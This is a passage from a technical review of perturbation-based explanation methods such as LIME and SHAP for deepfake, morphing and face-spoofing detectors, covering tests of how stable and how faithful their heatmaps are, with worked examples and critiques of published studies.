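The explanations themselves still used ordinary fills. *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris, 2025) later replaced these fills with pixels from a nearly identical copy of the fake, altered so that the detector would classify it as real. A face with hidden regions then still looks ordinary, which should reduce the out-of-distribution problem.

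The table gives the detector's accuracy after changes to the top three regions, and lower accuracy is better. SOBOL blurs regions by varying amounts and measures how much of the variation in the score comes from each region.

| Method and fill | DeepFakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes to the image | 0.978 | 0.977 | 0.982 | 0.924 |
| LIME, ordinary fill | 0.245 | 0.484 | 0.559 | 0.197 |
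| LIME, altered pixels | 0.205 | 0.392 | 0.378 | 0.056 |
| SHAP, ordinary fill | 0.450 | 0.637 | 0.543 | 0.344 |
| SHAP, altered pixels | 0.249 | 0.482 | 0.430 | 0.129 |
| SOBOL, ordinary fill | 0.490 | 0.512 | 0.574 | 0.313 |
| SOBOL, altered pixels | 0.383 | 0.555 | 0.506 | 0.152 |
| RISE, ordinary fill | 0.686 | 0.622 | 0.734 | 0.513 |
| RISE, altered pixels | 0.618 | 0.784 | 0.830 | 0.322 |

The new fill improved LIME and SHAP on every type of forgery, but it made RISE worse on two types and SOBOL worse on one. It also raised the time per image from 4.4 to 20.8 seconds for LIME and from 2.6 to 18.7 seconds for SHAP.

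### Is LIME really the best?

LIME's lead over SHAP is partly due to their different fills. In the ordinary versions, LIME used the image's mean colour and SHAP used a blur. With these fills, accuracy averaged over the four forgery types was 12 percentage points lower with LIME's top three regions than with SHAP's. The gap was 6 points when both methods used the altered pixels as the fill. On DeepFakes images, SHAP with this new fill did almost exactly as well as LIME with its old one.

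The scoring also favours LIME because both use SLIC regions, while the researchers had to average the other methods' heatmaps within those regions. If a square in SHAP's heatmap covers half the mouth and half a cheek, averaging divides its credit between two SLIC regions and may push both down the ranking. Repeating the test with a regular grid would show how much of LIME's lead depends on the shared regions.

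The explanation and the test also overlap in how they alter pixels, since both use the same kind of change against the same detector. Tsigos and colleagues argue that the two are separate, because the fill comes from changes to the whole image while the test changes only the regions ranked highest by the explanation. But a region where such changes easily alter the detector's output is likely to get a high attribution and then do well in the test, even if the detector relied mainly on something else. This could exaggerate the benefit of the new fill, though it can't explain why LIME also did well with ordinary fills.

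The results also lack a comparison with randomly chosen regions. Accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.245, but changing any three regions in the middle of the face might also have lowered it a good deal. The 1,270 images of each type are ten frames from each of only 127 videos, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,270 images from separate videos would.

Gowrisankar and Thing's test ranks the methods differently. They explained the genuine version of each face, then changed the matching region of the fake. LIME came last of five methods on XceptionNet for all three FaceForensics++ forgery types they tried. On MesoNet, a smaller detector, it came first for Face2Face and fourth for DeepFakes. Tsigos and colleagues ran this test on their own detector with a subset of 150 images per type, and SOBOL did best on three of the four types. LIME did worst on DeepFakes images, although it had come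 first on the same images in their own test. The test Tsigos and colleagues designed is probably better, since it doesn't depend on a map explaining a "real" verdict, but LIME's first place clearly depends on which test is used.

How well an explanation method performs may also depend on how good the detector is. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) reports that, across 20 generators of fakes, a detector's ability to recognise the fakes had a correlation of 0.94 with the faithfulness of its Grad-CAM heatmaps. Kuturin and colleagues compared 17 kinds of map on product photographs with local AI edits. On a detector that missed 96 of 100 edits, none did measurably better than a random map, while on a better detector, 12 did. In a separate check on the weaker detector, filling masked regions with a mean colour instead of a blur reversed whether the superpixel methods scored better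 or worse than the others. Neither study tested SHAP, and the second didn't focus on faces, but the results are a good reason not to assume that a ranking from one detector holds for another.

For the EfficientNetV2 detector on FaceForensics++, LIME with SLIC regions is a reasonable first choice. For any other detector, the user should repeat the comparison, include random regions, and try at least one test that doesn't alter the image the way the fill does.

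### Where there are only example pictures

Much of the other work that applies LIME to forged and spoofed faces shows a few heatmaps and interprets them by eye, which is still common for deepfakes. *An Explainable FFT-Based Spatial-Frequency Fusion Framework for Deepfake Detection* (2026) shows LIME and Grad-CAM maps for a few real and fake pairs. The maps were more diffuse for a fake that the detector identified with 62.3% confidence than for three pairs with over 98%. The paper presents this as a sign that clearer evidence leads to higher confidence. That is possible, but a few pairs can't establish it, and LIME's maps may also look diffuse when their scores contain more noise than signal.

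Morphing attack detection looks for passport photographs that blend two people's faces so that both can use the same document. *Empowering Morphing Attack Detection using Interpretable Image-Text Foundation Model* (Patwardhan, Ramachandra and Venkatesh, 2025) applied LIME to a detector that compares a face with written descriptions of genuine and morphed photographs. LIME highlighted the eyes in a morph that the detector caught, and the hair in a genuine photograph that it mistook for a morph. Patwardhan and colleagues found it hard to tell from these pictures which features had determined the decisions. The detector was also weak, because when set to miss 10% of morphs, it wrongly flagged about 30% of genuine digital photographs and 91% of genuine photographs that had been printed and scanned at low quality.

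*Self-Supervised Face Presentation Attack Detection with Dynamic Grayscale Snippets* (2022) shows LIME maps that highlight flaws in printed paper and the edges of a tablet. These cues are plausible, but the maps alone don't show how much the detector relies on them. One useful test would be to crop the tablet edges out of the test images and see whether accuracy falls. More recent work on presentation attacks often uses gradient methods instead, such as Shadman and colleagues' Ensemble-CAM, which combines three variants of Grad-CAM.

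*Explaining deep learning models for spoofing and deepfake detection* (Ge, Patino and colleagues, 2021) used SHAP to find unexpected behaviour in detectors of spoofed voices and differences between competing detectors. These findings are encouraging, but they don't show how reliable SHAP would be on a printed photograph or a silicone mask.

### Better tests for morphs and spoofs

In *Focused LRP*, Seibold, Hilsmann and Eisert (2021) propose a test of explanations for morphing detectors. They replace the pixels that an explanation marks as important with the matching pixels from one of the genuine photographs used to make the morph, and blend the edges. Filling those pixels with a plain colour or random noise would make the image unlike any aligned face. The detector would still have to classify it as genuine or morphed, and the result would reveal little about the explanation.

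Seibold and colleagues compared three methods that work backwards through the network, but did not test LIME or SHAP. Sensitivity maps, which show where small changes would affect the output most, were best at finding pixels whose replacement changed the verdict. The method Seibold and colleagues developed was best at finding pixels that activated the units that respond to morphs. So the regions that most easily change a verdict may not be the ones with the clearest signs of morphing, which a border guard would want to see. The tests by Tsigos and colleagues measure only how easily the verdict changes.

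The genuine photograph could also serve as the fill for LIME or SHAP. If the morph scores 0.95 and the genuine photograph 0.05, the Shapley values of the regions add up to the 0.90 difference, and any region that is identical in both photographs gets exactly zero. This method requires the original photograph, so it would be useful for testing a detector in the laboratory but not for explaining the score of a suspicious passport photograph at a border.

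For presentation attacks, Sequeira, Silva and colleagues, in *Interpretable Biometrics*, proposed using explanations to evaluate the detectors themselves. Sequeira, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021), in *An exploratory study of interpretability for face presentation attack detection*, list four properties that a good detector's explanations should have:

- The explanation of an image should be similar whether or not the image was in the training data.
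- It should be similar whether or not the detector was trained on that type of attack.
- Different images with the same label should have similar explanations.
- The explanation should make sense to a person, who would probably reach the same verdict from it.

A detector could satisfy the last property, plausibility, without its explanations being faithful. The study tested only the two properties that concern the type of attack and images with the same label. The researchers trained detectors on different combinations of seven attacks, including printed photographs, screens and paper masks, and compared the Grad-CAM maps. The maps for the same genuine face varied considerably with the attacks in the training data, but less when the detector had seen more types. Among detectors trained on all but one type, the average difference between maps was 0.54 for genuine faces and 0.52 for attacks.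 It's hard to judge whether 0.54 is large because the scale has no natural reference point, and the researchers acknowledge that there is no ground truth for a good explanation.

Large differences can appear even when the explanations are good. A detector trained on paper masks may rely on different cues from one trained on screens, and faithful maps of the two should then differ. Anyone who repeats the study with LIME or sampled SHAP values should first run each explanation several times on the same detector, because random sampling alone could produce some of the variation.

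## Testing whether the explanation is stable

Rerunning an explanation with a new random seed tests only one kind of stability. An explanation that stays the same in every rerun may still change when the camera moves slightly or the user picks different background images. A failure means something different in each of these three tests.

### Seeds, images and settings

The seed test repeats the explanation of an image and changes only the random seed. If the attributions change noticeably, the sample of altered copies was too small. More copies will reduce the variation, which comes from the sampling and not from the classifier.

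The image test makes a small change to the photograph, such as adding a little noise, without changing the prediction. A failure here is harder to interpret because the method may be oversensitive, the segmentation algorithm may have drawn different regions, or the classifier may be using different evidence in the new picture. For example, when a traveller turns slightly, a face matcher may start to rely on the right eye instead of the left.

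The settings test changes a setting the user chose, such as the number of copies, the size of the regions or the sample of background images. If doubling the number of copies changes the result, the original run had not converged, which is the same fault the seed test detects. If different regions or background images change the result, more copies won't help, because the explanation now measures something different. The user then has to justify one setting or report both results.

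A deterministic method always passes the seed test because it makes no random choices. The grey-square method, for example, always gives the same heatmap for a given image and square size. But Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) found in *SAM* that the heatmap depends heavily on the square's size. For a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, squares 5, 17 and 29 pixels wide all gave blank heatmaps, because none hid enough of the ball to affect the score. A deterministic method can also fail the image test, because a slightly different input may give a different heatmap.

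Fixing LIME's random seed also makes its output repeatable. This helps other people reproduce the result, but any error from that seed remains.

### What the measures hide

Suppose two runs on the same face give these attributions.

| Region | Run 1 | Rank | Run 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 0.31 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Nose | 0.30 | 2 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Mouth | 0.10 | 3 | 0.10 | 3 |
| Hair | 0.03 | 4 | 0.02 | 5 |
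| Backdrop | 0.02 | 5 | 0.03 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With $M$ regions, and $d_i$ for the difference between region $i$'s two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{M(M^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8.$$

The eyes and the nose are the top two regions in both runs, so the Jaccard index for the top two is 1. Both measures suggest good agreement, but the top region differs between the runs, and a reader will probably remember the top region.

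Spearman's correlation does not show where two rankings disagree, because swapping the top two regions lowers it as much as swapping the bottom two. The Jaccard index ignores the order of regions within the set and depends on the cut-off. Here it is 1 for the top two or three regions but 0.6 for the top four.

Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the list, and a setting called $p$ controls how much more. For these two runs, the overlap is 0.77 with $p = 0.8$ and 0.20 with $p = 0.2$. The lower value puts 80% of the weight on the first place. A published overlap score is therefore hard to interpret without the value of $p$.

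Ranks also don't show how large a change is. The Euclidean distance between the two runs is only 0.02, so the eyes and the nose are practically tied. If the second run had given the eyes 0.15 and the nose 0.46, every rank would be the same as in the table, but the disagreement would be serious. However, the distance can be tiny even when the top region has changed.

Near-ties between regions are common when the sample is poor. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) notes that LIME sometimes gives every region a small and almost equal coefficient. The ranking of the regions is then mostly noise.

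Measures that rank regions by the absolute size of their attributions can miss a change of sign. A region with an attribution of 0.05 in one run and −0.05 in the next may keep its rank, even though it supports the match in the first run and counts against it in the second.

Some studies compare whole heatmaps instead of lists of regions. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures window by window, and equals 1 if they are identical. Bansal and colleagues also used a measure that compares the edges in the heatmaps. LIME scored high on this measure even when it did not on SSIM, probably because the superpixel outlines stayed the same while the attributions inside them changed.

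### LIME with a different seed

In 2020, Bansal and colleagues ran LIME with five random seeds on 1,735 ImageNet photographs, each divided into about 50 SLIC regions. The average SSIM between the first seed's heatmap and the others was 0.59 for GoogLeNet and 0.56 for ResNet-50. Heatmaps made from 500 perturbed copies of a photograph also differed from those made from 1,000.

The researchers repeated the test on versions of both networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to pixels. This training made gradient-based heatmaps much more stable, but LIME's SSIM rose only to 0.71 and 0.67, and the other similarity measures showed no consistent improvement. The researchers suggest that the training protects against small changes to pixels but not against the loss of whole superpixels.

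Changing the seed affected some quality scores much more than others. For ResNet-50, the error in locating the object averaged 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.16 across seeds. The insertion score averaged 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Quite different heatmaps can therefore get similar insertion scores.

Varying the number of superpixels changed the average insertion score 130 times as much as varying the seed, as measured by the standard deviation. The gap is probably much smaller for a single photograph, because these scores are averages over all 1,735 photographs. If the seed's effects on different photographs are independent, averaging shrinks them about 42-fold, but it does not shrink a consistent effect of the number of superpixels. For the same reason, a method can have a steady score in a published table even though its individual explanations change from run to run.

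### Small changes to the image

In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) ran the image test on four networks and about 70,000 images from ImageNet, COCO and CIFAR-10. They compared integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM and LIME under geometric changes (a 15-degree rotation and a 20-pixel shift), photometric changes (extra brightness and random noise) and heavy JPEG compression.

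A pair of images counted only if the network's top class was the same for both. Otherwise the two explanations would be for different predictions, and a difference between them would not show that the method was unstable. This filter removed up to 99% of the pairs in some conditions. The filter is still loose, because a class can stay on top even if its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.40. For a face matcher, a stricter version would require the same decision and nearly the same similarity score.

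The combined score is the average of SSIM, the Jaccard index for the top 100 values in the heatmap, and Spearman's correlation rescaled as $(\rho + 1)/2$. The rescaling turns a correlation of zero, which unrelated rankings would give, into 0.5. The table shows the ImageNet results with the correlation converted back to its usual scale.

| Method | SSIM | Spearman, rescaled | Spearman, usual scale | Jaccard, top 100 | Combined |
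|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.93 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.21 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.14 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.16 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The correlation of 0.16 for LIME's ranking is about as low as those for integrated gradients and GradientSHAP, and all three are closer to no agreement than to good agreement. This doesn't support Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's conclusion that LIME's ranking is comparatively well preserved even though its heatmap shifts.

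Grad-CAM leads partly because its maps lack detail. On a typical convolutional network, it produces a 7-by-7 grid and enlarges it to the size of the photograph, so small changes in the image tend not to show up in the map. A map that never changes would score even higher on stability, as Xu-Darme and colleagues showed with a sham method.

LIME's score may be too low for two reasons. First, the study doesn't report how much LIME's explanation changes when it is rerun on the same photograph, so the score mixes sensitivity to the image with sampling noise. Second, the Jaccard index is a poor measure for LIME. With about 100 superpixels, each covers roughly 1,500 of the heatmap's 150,528 values, and all the values within a superpixel are equal, so the choice of the top 100 values is largely arbitrary.

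Explanations appeared less stable after geometric changes than after photometric ones. Averaged over the three methods other than LIME, the combined score was 0.497 after geometric changes, 0.557 after photometric changes and 0.576 after compression. But the researchers describe no step that rotates the second heatmap back before comparing it with the first. If a dog's head moves across the picture and the highlight moves with it, the heatmap still marks the same feature, but the score falls. Aligning the heatmaps would show how much of the gap remains.

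According to the supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, 36% to 68% of the ImageNet pairs passed the filter after rotation, depending on the network, and 70% to 73% passed after added noise, but fewer than 0.1% passed after the shift, the brightness change or the compression. The geometric and photometric averages therefore mostly compare rotation with noise.

Such low survival rates are surprising, because ImageNet networks usually keep most of their predictions after changes this mild, and a preprocessing error may be to blame. The paper also gives 553 as the smallest number of surviving pairs in any condition, but 0.1% of the 40,000 ImageNet images is only 40. Some averages in the paper don't match the supplement either. On COCO, the researchers gave each network a new output layer and did no further training, so those explanations may concern nearly arbitrary predictions.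 The ImageNet results for rotation and noise are the most useful, and there the supplement gives the same overall pattern:

| Method | Combined score after rotation | Combined score after noise |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.73 to 0.78 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.61 to 0.77 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.47 to 0.49 | 0.57 to 0.63 |
| LIME | 0.37 to 0.41 | 0.47 to 0.57 |

### A different background sample

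Those tests used GradientSHAP with a single black fill, so they did not measure the effect of changing the background images. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined this effect in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, but only on tabular data such as loan applications and medical records. They ran KernelSHAP and permutation sampling five times on each case, drawing a new background sample of 100 records each time.

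The clearest result comes from a set of 9,000 borrowers described by ten features. For a neural network called FT-Transformer, the most important feature differed between two runs in 43% of comparisons, and it was not the same across all five runs in 68% of cases. KernelSHAP evaluated all 1,024 sets of features, so these differences must have come from the background sample. For a smaller set of German loan applicants, the figures were only 4% and 8%.

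Many features had small attributions, so small changes were enough to reorder them. Euclidean distance would not have shown this reordering, because almost none of the distances exceeded the threshold that Hwang and colleagues had set for a notable difference.

High confidence didn't guarantee a stable explanation either. The network gave one German applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk, but two runs of the explanation shared none of their top three features. Across five runs, the attribution for existing credits had a median of 0.004 and a maximum of 0.084. An applicant who saw only one run could easily have tried to change the wrong feature.

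When the background sample grew from 100 to 1,600 records, the share of comparisons in which the borrowers' top three features differed fell from 49% to 19%. Replacing the random sample with 100 cluster centres also made the runs agree more closely, but it often moved them away from the result for the full training data, because the cluster centres define a different background distribution. With a decision tree, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons with cluster centres and 6% with random samples.

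These percentages can't be assumed to hold for photographs, where the number of regions and the dependence between them are very different. But the same problem affects any explanation that fills hidden regions from a sample of other images. It doesn't arise with a fixed black fill, because there is no background sample to vary.

### Methods built to be steadier

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) introduced S-LIME, which sets the number of copies during the run, according to how many it needs. It uses a version of LIME that adds features to the surrogate one at a time, each time choosing the feature most correlated with the remaining errors. With 1,000 copies, ordinary LIME often made this choice unreliably. In 100 runs on one case from a breast cancer dataset, only three features were consistently among the five selected.

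At each step, S-LIME asks whether a fresh sample would lead to the same choice. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be the correlations of the two leading candidates, $n$ the number of copies, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the difference for a single copy. The choice passes if

$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}},$$

where $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The 2 is there because both the current sample and the imagined new one contain noise. If the choice fails, the program increases the number of copies to

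$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2,$$

where $Z_p$ is the observed gap divided by the square root in the first formula. For example, if 1,000 copies give a $Z_p$ of 0.8, S-LIME needs about 4,200.

S-LIME takes longer to run than LIME, and its running time is less predictable. If two regions matter equally, no number of copies will separate them, so the program needs a limit on how many it generates. S-LIME also doesn't fix LIME's other weaknesses, since a larger sample can't correct a misleading fill or a surrogate that fits badly.

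BayLIME combines the estimate from the altered copies with prior knowledge about each region. Suppose two runs estimate a region's importance as 0.05 and 0.25, the prior is 0.30, and BayLIME weights prior and estimate equally. The results are 0.175 and 0.275, so the gap halves, but the average rises from 0.15 to 0.225. If the prior is wrong, the explanation becomes steadier but less accurate. A prior taken from Grad-CAM also requires access to the network's internals.

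Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2024), in *SLICE*, deal with changes of sign. Their method resamples the altered copies, fits a surrogate to each new sample and estimates how often each superpixel's coefficient would be positive. If that probability is $q$, the sign entropy is

$$H = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q),$$

which is 0 when the sign never changes, 0.47 when it is positive nine times out of ten, and 1 when both signs are equally likely. SLICE removes superpixels with an entropy above zero from the explanation, leaves them visible in all further copies, and repeats the process. It also replaces LIME's fill with a blur and chooses the strength at which a linear surrogate fits best.

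Bora and colleagues tested SLICE on 100 photographs and two networks, with 20 runs for each combination. It was much more consistent than LIME or BayLIME with a Grad-CAM prior. Most of the gain came from the blur, and SLICE did nearly as well without the removal step.

Both parts of SLICE have drawbacks. A slight blur keeps the altered copies close to the original, but the explanation then measures how the classifier responds to losing fine detail rather than the whole region. Removing superpixels with unstable signs can also hide an interaction. For the forgery detector that compares the two halves of a face, LIME's coefficients are close to zero and their signs depend on the sample, so SLICE could remove the regions the detector uses.

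Bandyopadhyay, Bindra and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of 'SLICE'*, confirmed that SLICE is more consistent than LIME but disputed that it is more faithful. LIME's explanations often overlapped the outlined objects better than SLICE's did, though overlap mostly measures plausibility. They also proposed GRID-LIME, which divides the image into regular cells. Like the coarse grid on scanned documents, this makes the explanations more stable, but the cells can cut across objects.

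*BELIEF* (Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that penalises unstable signs while fitting the surrogate. The method was about as consistent as SLICE and ran much faster. It still removes regions, so the objection about interactions probably applies here too.

Deterministic variants avoid random copies. DLIME clusters an existing dataset and fits the surrogate to the records in the cluster nearest to the case being explained. Two runs on the same data then give the same explanation, but changing the dataset or the clustering can change it. This method is hard to apply to photographs, because few real pictures are close variants of the one being explained. If the image has only about ten regions, running the model on every combination of hidden and visible regions is a better way to avoid random copies.

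### When to stop adding copies

LIME's convergence theorem is far too loose to set the number of copies, but a rule similar to S-LIME's works for both LIME and sampled SHAP values. The user first decides which comparison matters, for example whether the eyes outrank the backdrop, and then runs the explanation with five different seeds. Let $\bar d$ be the average difference between the two attributions and $s$ its standard deviation over the five runs. The user can stop if

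$$|\bar d| \ge 2.3\,s.$$

If the differences are roughly normally distributed, another run of the same size will then give the same order about 95% of the time. The factor is larger than 1.645 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the average and the spread.

If the difference is too small, the user multiplies the number of copies by $(2.3\,s/\bar d)^2$ and repeats the five runs. With $\bar d = 0.04$ and $s = 0.03$, that means about three times as many copies. The user should cap the number of copies, perhaps at 20,000 per run. If two regions remain unresolved at that limit, the report should call them tied for practical purposes.

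This rule covers only the seed test. The user should also repeat the explanation on a few slightly altered photographs, keeping the regions fixed and reversing any rotation or shift before comparing heatmaps. It should also be repeated with at least one other reasonable background sample or fill. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of attributions and ranks over several runs, which suggests the following minimum for images.

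| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Runs and copies | 5 seeds, 3,000 copies each |
| Attribution of each region | eyes: median 0.31, range 0.27 to 0.35 |
| Rank of each region | eyes: first in 4 runs, second in 1 |
| Frequency in the top three | eyes: 5 of 5 runs |
| Changes of sign | backdrop: positive in 3 runs, negative in 2 |
| Altered photographs | light noise, 20 versions, 18 kept the decision; eyes first in 16 of the 18 |
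| Changed setting | second set of 100 background images: eyes still first, nose falls from second to fourth |

A published heatmap should show the median over the runs, not the most attractive run. In this example, it should leave the backdrop uncoloured, because it is unclear from the five runs whether the backdrop raises or lowers the score.

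## Testing whether the explanation is faithful

An explanation can rank the eyes as the most important region in every run and still be wrong about how the classifier works. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that there is no true attribution to compare it with. Most tests therefore check something the explanation implies, such as that hiding the top-ranked regions will lower the classifier's score. A few tests use networks whose workings the researchers know because they set every weight themselves.

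### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test hides the regions one at a time, highest attribution first, and records the score after each step. The result is the area under the curve of these scores, which is small if the score falls early.

For the three-region face, LIME and SHAP both rank the eyes (E) and nose (N) equally and the backdrop (B) last. Two orders therefore fit the explanation: E, N, B and N, E, B. The reverse of the first is B, N, E.

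| Order of hiding | Nothing hidden | One hidden | Two hidden | All hidden | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, N, B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| B, N, E | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.43 |

If each region counts as a third of the image and straight lines join the scores, the first area is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{0.90+0.20}{2} + \frac{0.20+0.10}{2} + \frac{0.10+0.10}{2}\right) = 0.27.$$

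An area of 0.27 is hard to interpret without knowing what a random ranking would score. The average over all six orders is 0.33, so the explanation beats chance by about 0.07. *EvalAttAI* (2023) makes the same comparison for deletion and insertion.

The insertion test starts with everything hidden and reveals the most important regions first, so a larger area is better. Inserting in the order E, N, B gives 0.43, the same as deleting in the order B, N, E, because both tests run the classifier on the same four pictures. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) shows that inserting in one order gives the same area as deleting in the reverse order when both tests use the same fill and change one part at a time. Good results on both tests are then not independent evidence.

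Both tests use only the order of the regions, so an explanation that gives the backdrop 0.10 and one that gives it zero get the same area if they rank the regions in the same order.

The areas also depend on the fill. Suppose again that replacing black with a plain wall raises the score for the eyes and nose together from 0.60 to 0.90. The area for the order B, N, E rises from 0.43 to 0.53, while the area for E, N, B stays at 0.27, even though the classifier and the rankings haven't changed. The explanation depends on the fill too, since the same change lowered the backdrop's Shapley value from 0.10 to 0.

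### Is it circular to use one fill for both?

The deletion test is partly circular because it reuses four of the eight scores that produced the attributions for the face. For a linear classifier, hiding a region lowers the score by exactly its LIME coefficient, which is also its Shapley value. Ranking regions by these values therefore gives the smallest possible area under the deletion curve, provided each region counts as one step and the test uses the same fill as the explanation.

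Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved similar results for other methods in *Back to the Baseline*. With a linear classifier and a fill of zero, the grey-square method, RISE and integrated gradients are all optimal on deletion. If the test adds random noise to the pixels instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, are optimal. Setting a pixel to zero changes the score by the pixel's weight times its value, while the average effect of adding noise depends only on the weight, so the choice of fill can decide which method scores best.

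A deletion test that uses the same fill as LIME can still catch errors. Its first steps hide only one or two regions, which almost never happens in LIME's copies of an image with 60 regions, so the surrogate may describe such pictures badly. The test can also expose sampling error, but not a misleading fill. For example, if a classifier uses only the backdrop's total brightness, LIME gives the backdrop a weight of zero because its default fill preserves that brightness. A deletion test with the same fill doesn't change the classifier's output either, so it fails to reveal the mistake.

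Testing with a different fill could expose this mistake, but a poor result would be harder to interpret because the explanation may still be accurate for the fill used to make it. The clearest design is to make two explanations, each with a different fill, and test both explanations with each fill.

The fill can also make the deletion test useless. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared heatmaps for a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They ran the test with four ways of removing patches.

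| Removal | Random ranking | Six heatmap methods |
|---|---|---|
| Black, far below normal intensities | 0.355 | 0.346 to 0.358 |
| White, far above normal intensities | 0.409 | 0.332 to 0.383 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 to 0.388 |
| Masking the patches' attention | 0.512 | 0.336 to 0.417 |

When Poolpol and colleagues filled patches with black, the heatmaps did about as well as a random ranking, much as in Jain and colleagues' ablation test on ResNet-50. Poolpol and colleagues recommend attention masking, which stops the transformer from using the patch. Masking separated the heatmap methods from the random ranking most clearly, but filling patches with the scan's own lowest intensity worked almost as well. The extreme value of their black therefore seems to have been a bigger problem than using a fixed fill. They tested neither LIME nor SHAP, and their classifier was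 right only 57% of the time.

Insertion results look steadier than deletion results when the fill changes, but Picard and colleagues found that this is because about 80% of a typical insertion score comes from steps at which the image is far out of distribution. The test starts with only fill, so it may mostly reward heatmaps that quickly make the image look normal. Of the many fills the team tried, those that removed the most information also produced the strangest images.

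### Keeping only the important regions

A sufficiency test keeps the top-ranked regions, hides the rest and checks whether the classifier's decision stays the same. With only the eyes and nose visible, the face scores 0.60, so those regions are sufficient at a match threshold of 0.50 but not at 0.80. If the hidden regions are filled with the plain wall instead, the score is 0.90, which passes both thresholds.

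The test must limit how much of the image the explanation can keep. Xu-Darme and colleagues tested a sham map that marks everything as important except one corner of the image. It got a perfect result on average drop, which measures how much the score falls when the pixels marked unimportant are removed, but the worst result of all the methods on deletion. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) avoids the problem by testing sufficiency with a fixed 10% or 20% of the pixels.

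In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) let the user set how reliably the image regions kept in an explanation should preserve the classifier's prediction. They then compare explanations by how little of the image each needs to meet that level. FastSHAP did best of five methods on six image collections. Measures based on superpixels worked better than those based on single pixels.

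In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues hide either the top-ranked patches or everything else, and count how often the predicted class changes. Unlike measuring lost accuracy, counting changes allows a fair comparison between an accurate classifier and a poor one.

A region can be sufficient without being necessary. The face classifier that needs only one visible eye gives the same answer whether the left eye is the only part kept or the only part hidden. An explanation that marks only the left eye therefore passes the sufficiency test but would fail the deletion test. Running both tests shows that the classifier has a second source of evidence.

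### Do the attributions have the right sizes?

Correlation tests use the values of the attributions, not just their order. Sensitivity-N repeatedly hides a new random set of $N$ pixels or regions, and records the change in the score and the sum of the attributions for that set. The result is the correlation between these two quantities across all the sets.

Starting from the intact face, hiding only the eyes or only the nose lowers the score by 0.70, and hiding only the backdrop lowers it by 0.30. The Shapley values are 0.35 for the eyes, 0.35 for the nose and 0.10 for the backdrop. The correlation between the drops and the Shapley values is therefore 1, even though each drop is at least twice the corresponding Shapley value.

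Infidelity is stricter because it uses the squared difference. If $H$ is a randomly chosen set of hidden regions, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_H\Big[\Big(\sum_{i \in H}\phi_i - \big(v(N) - v(N \setminus H)\big)\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $v(N)$ is the score of the intact image. For the face, with one region hidden at a time, it is

$$\frac{0.35^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.20^2}{3} = 0.095.$$

An explanation that scores each region by how much the model's output drops when that region alone is hidden would have an infidelity of zero, the best possible value. LIME approaches this explanation when its kernel is very narrow. But this version of the test only measures what happens close to the intact image, so the result doesn't mean the Shapley values are wrong. Anyone using infidelity to compare LIME with SHAP should therefore check which sets of regions the test hides, since that choice can favour one definition of importance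 over the other.

### Retraining the network, or repairing the image

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of giving the network unfamiliar images. Their method, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), explains every training and test image and replaces the top-ranked pixels with the mean colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on images with mean-coloured gaps, a fall in its accuracy suggests that the missing pixels carried information.

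A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore occurred because the altered images were unlike those the network had been trained on.

On ROAR, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Two methods that combine the gradients from several noisy copies of an image did much better. Hooker and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP, and the amount of computation required may be one reason few people do. At 1,000 model runs per image, LIME would need more than a billion runs to explain ImageNet's training set once.

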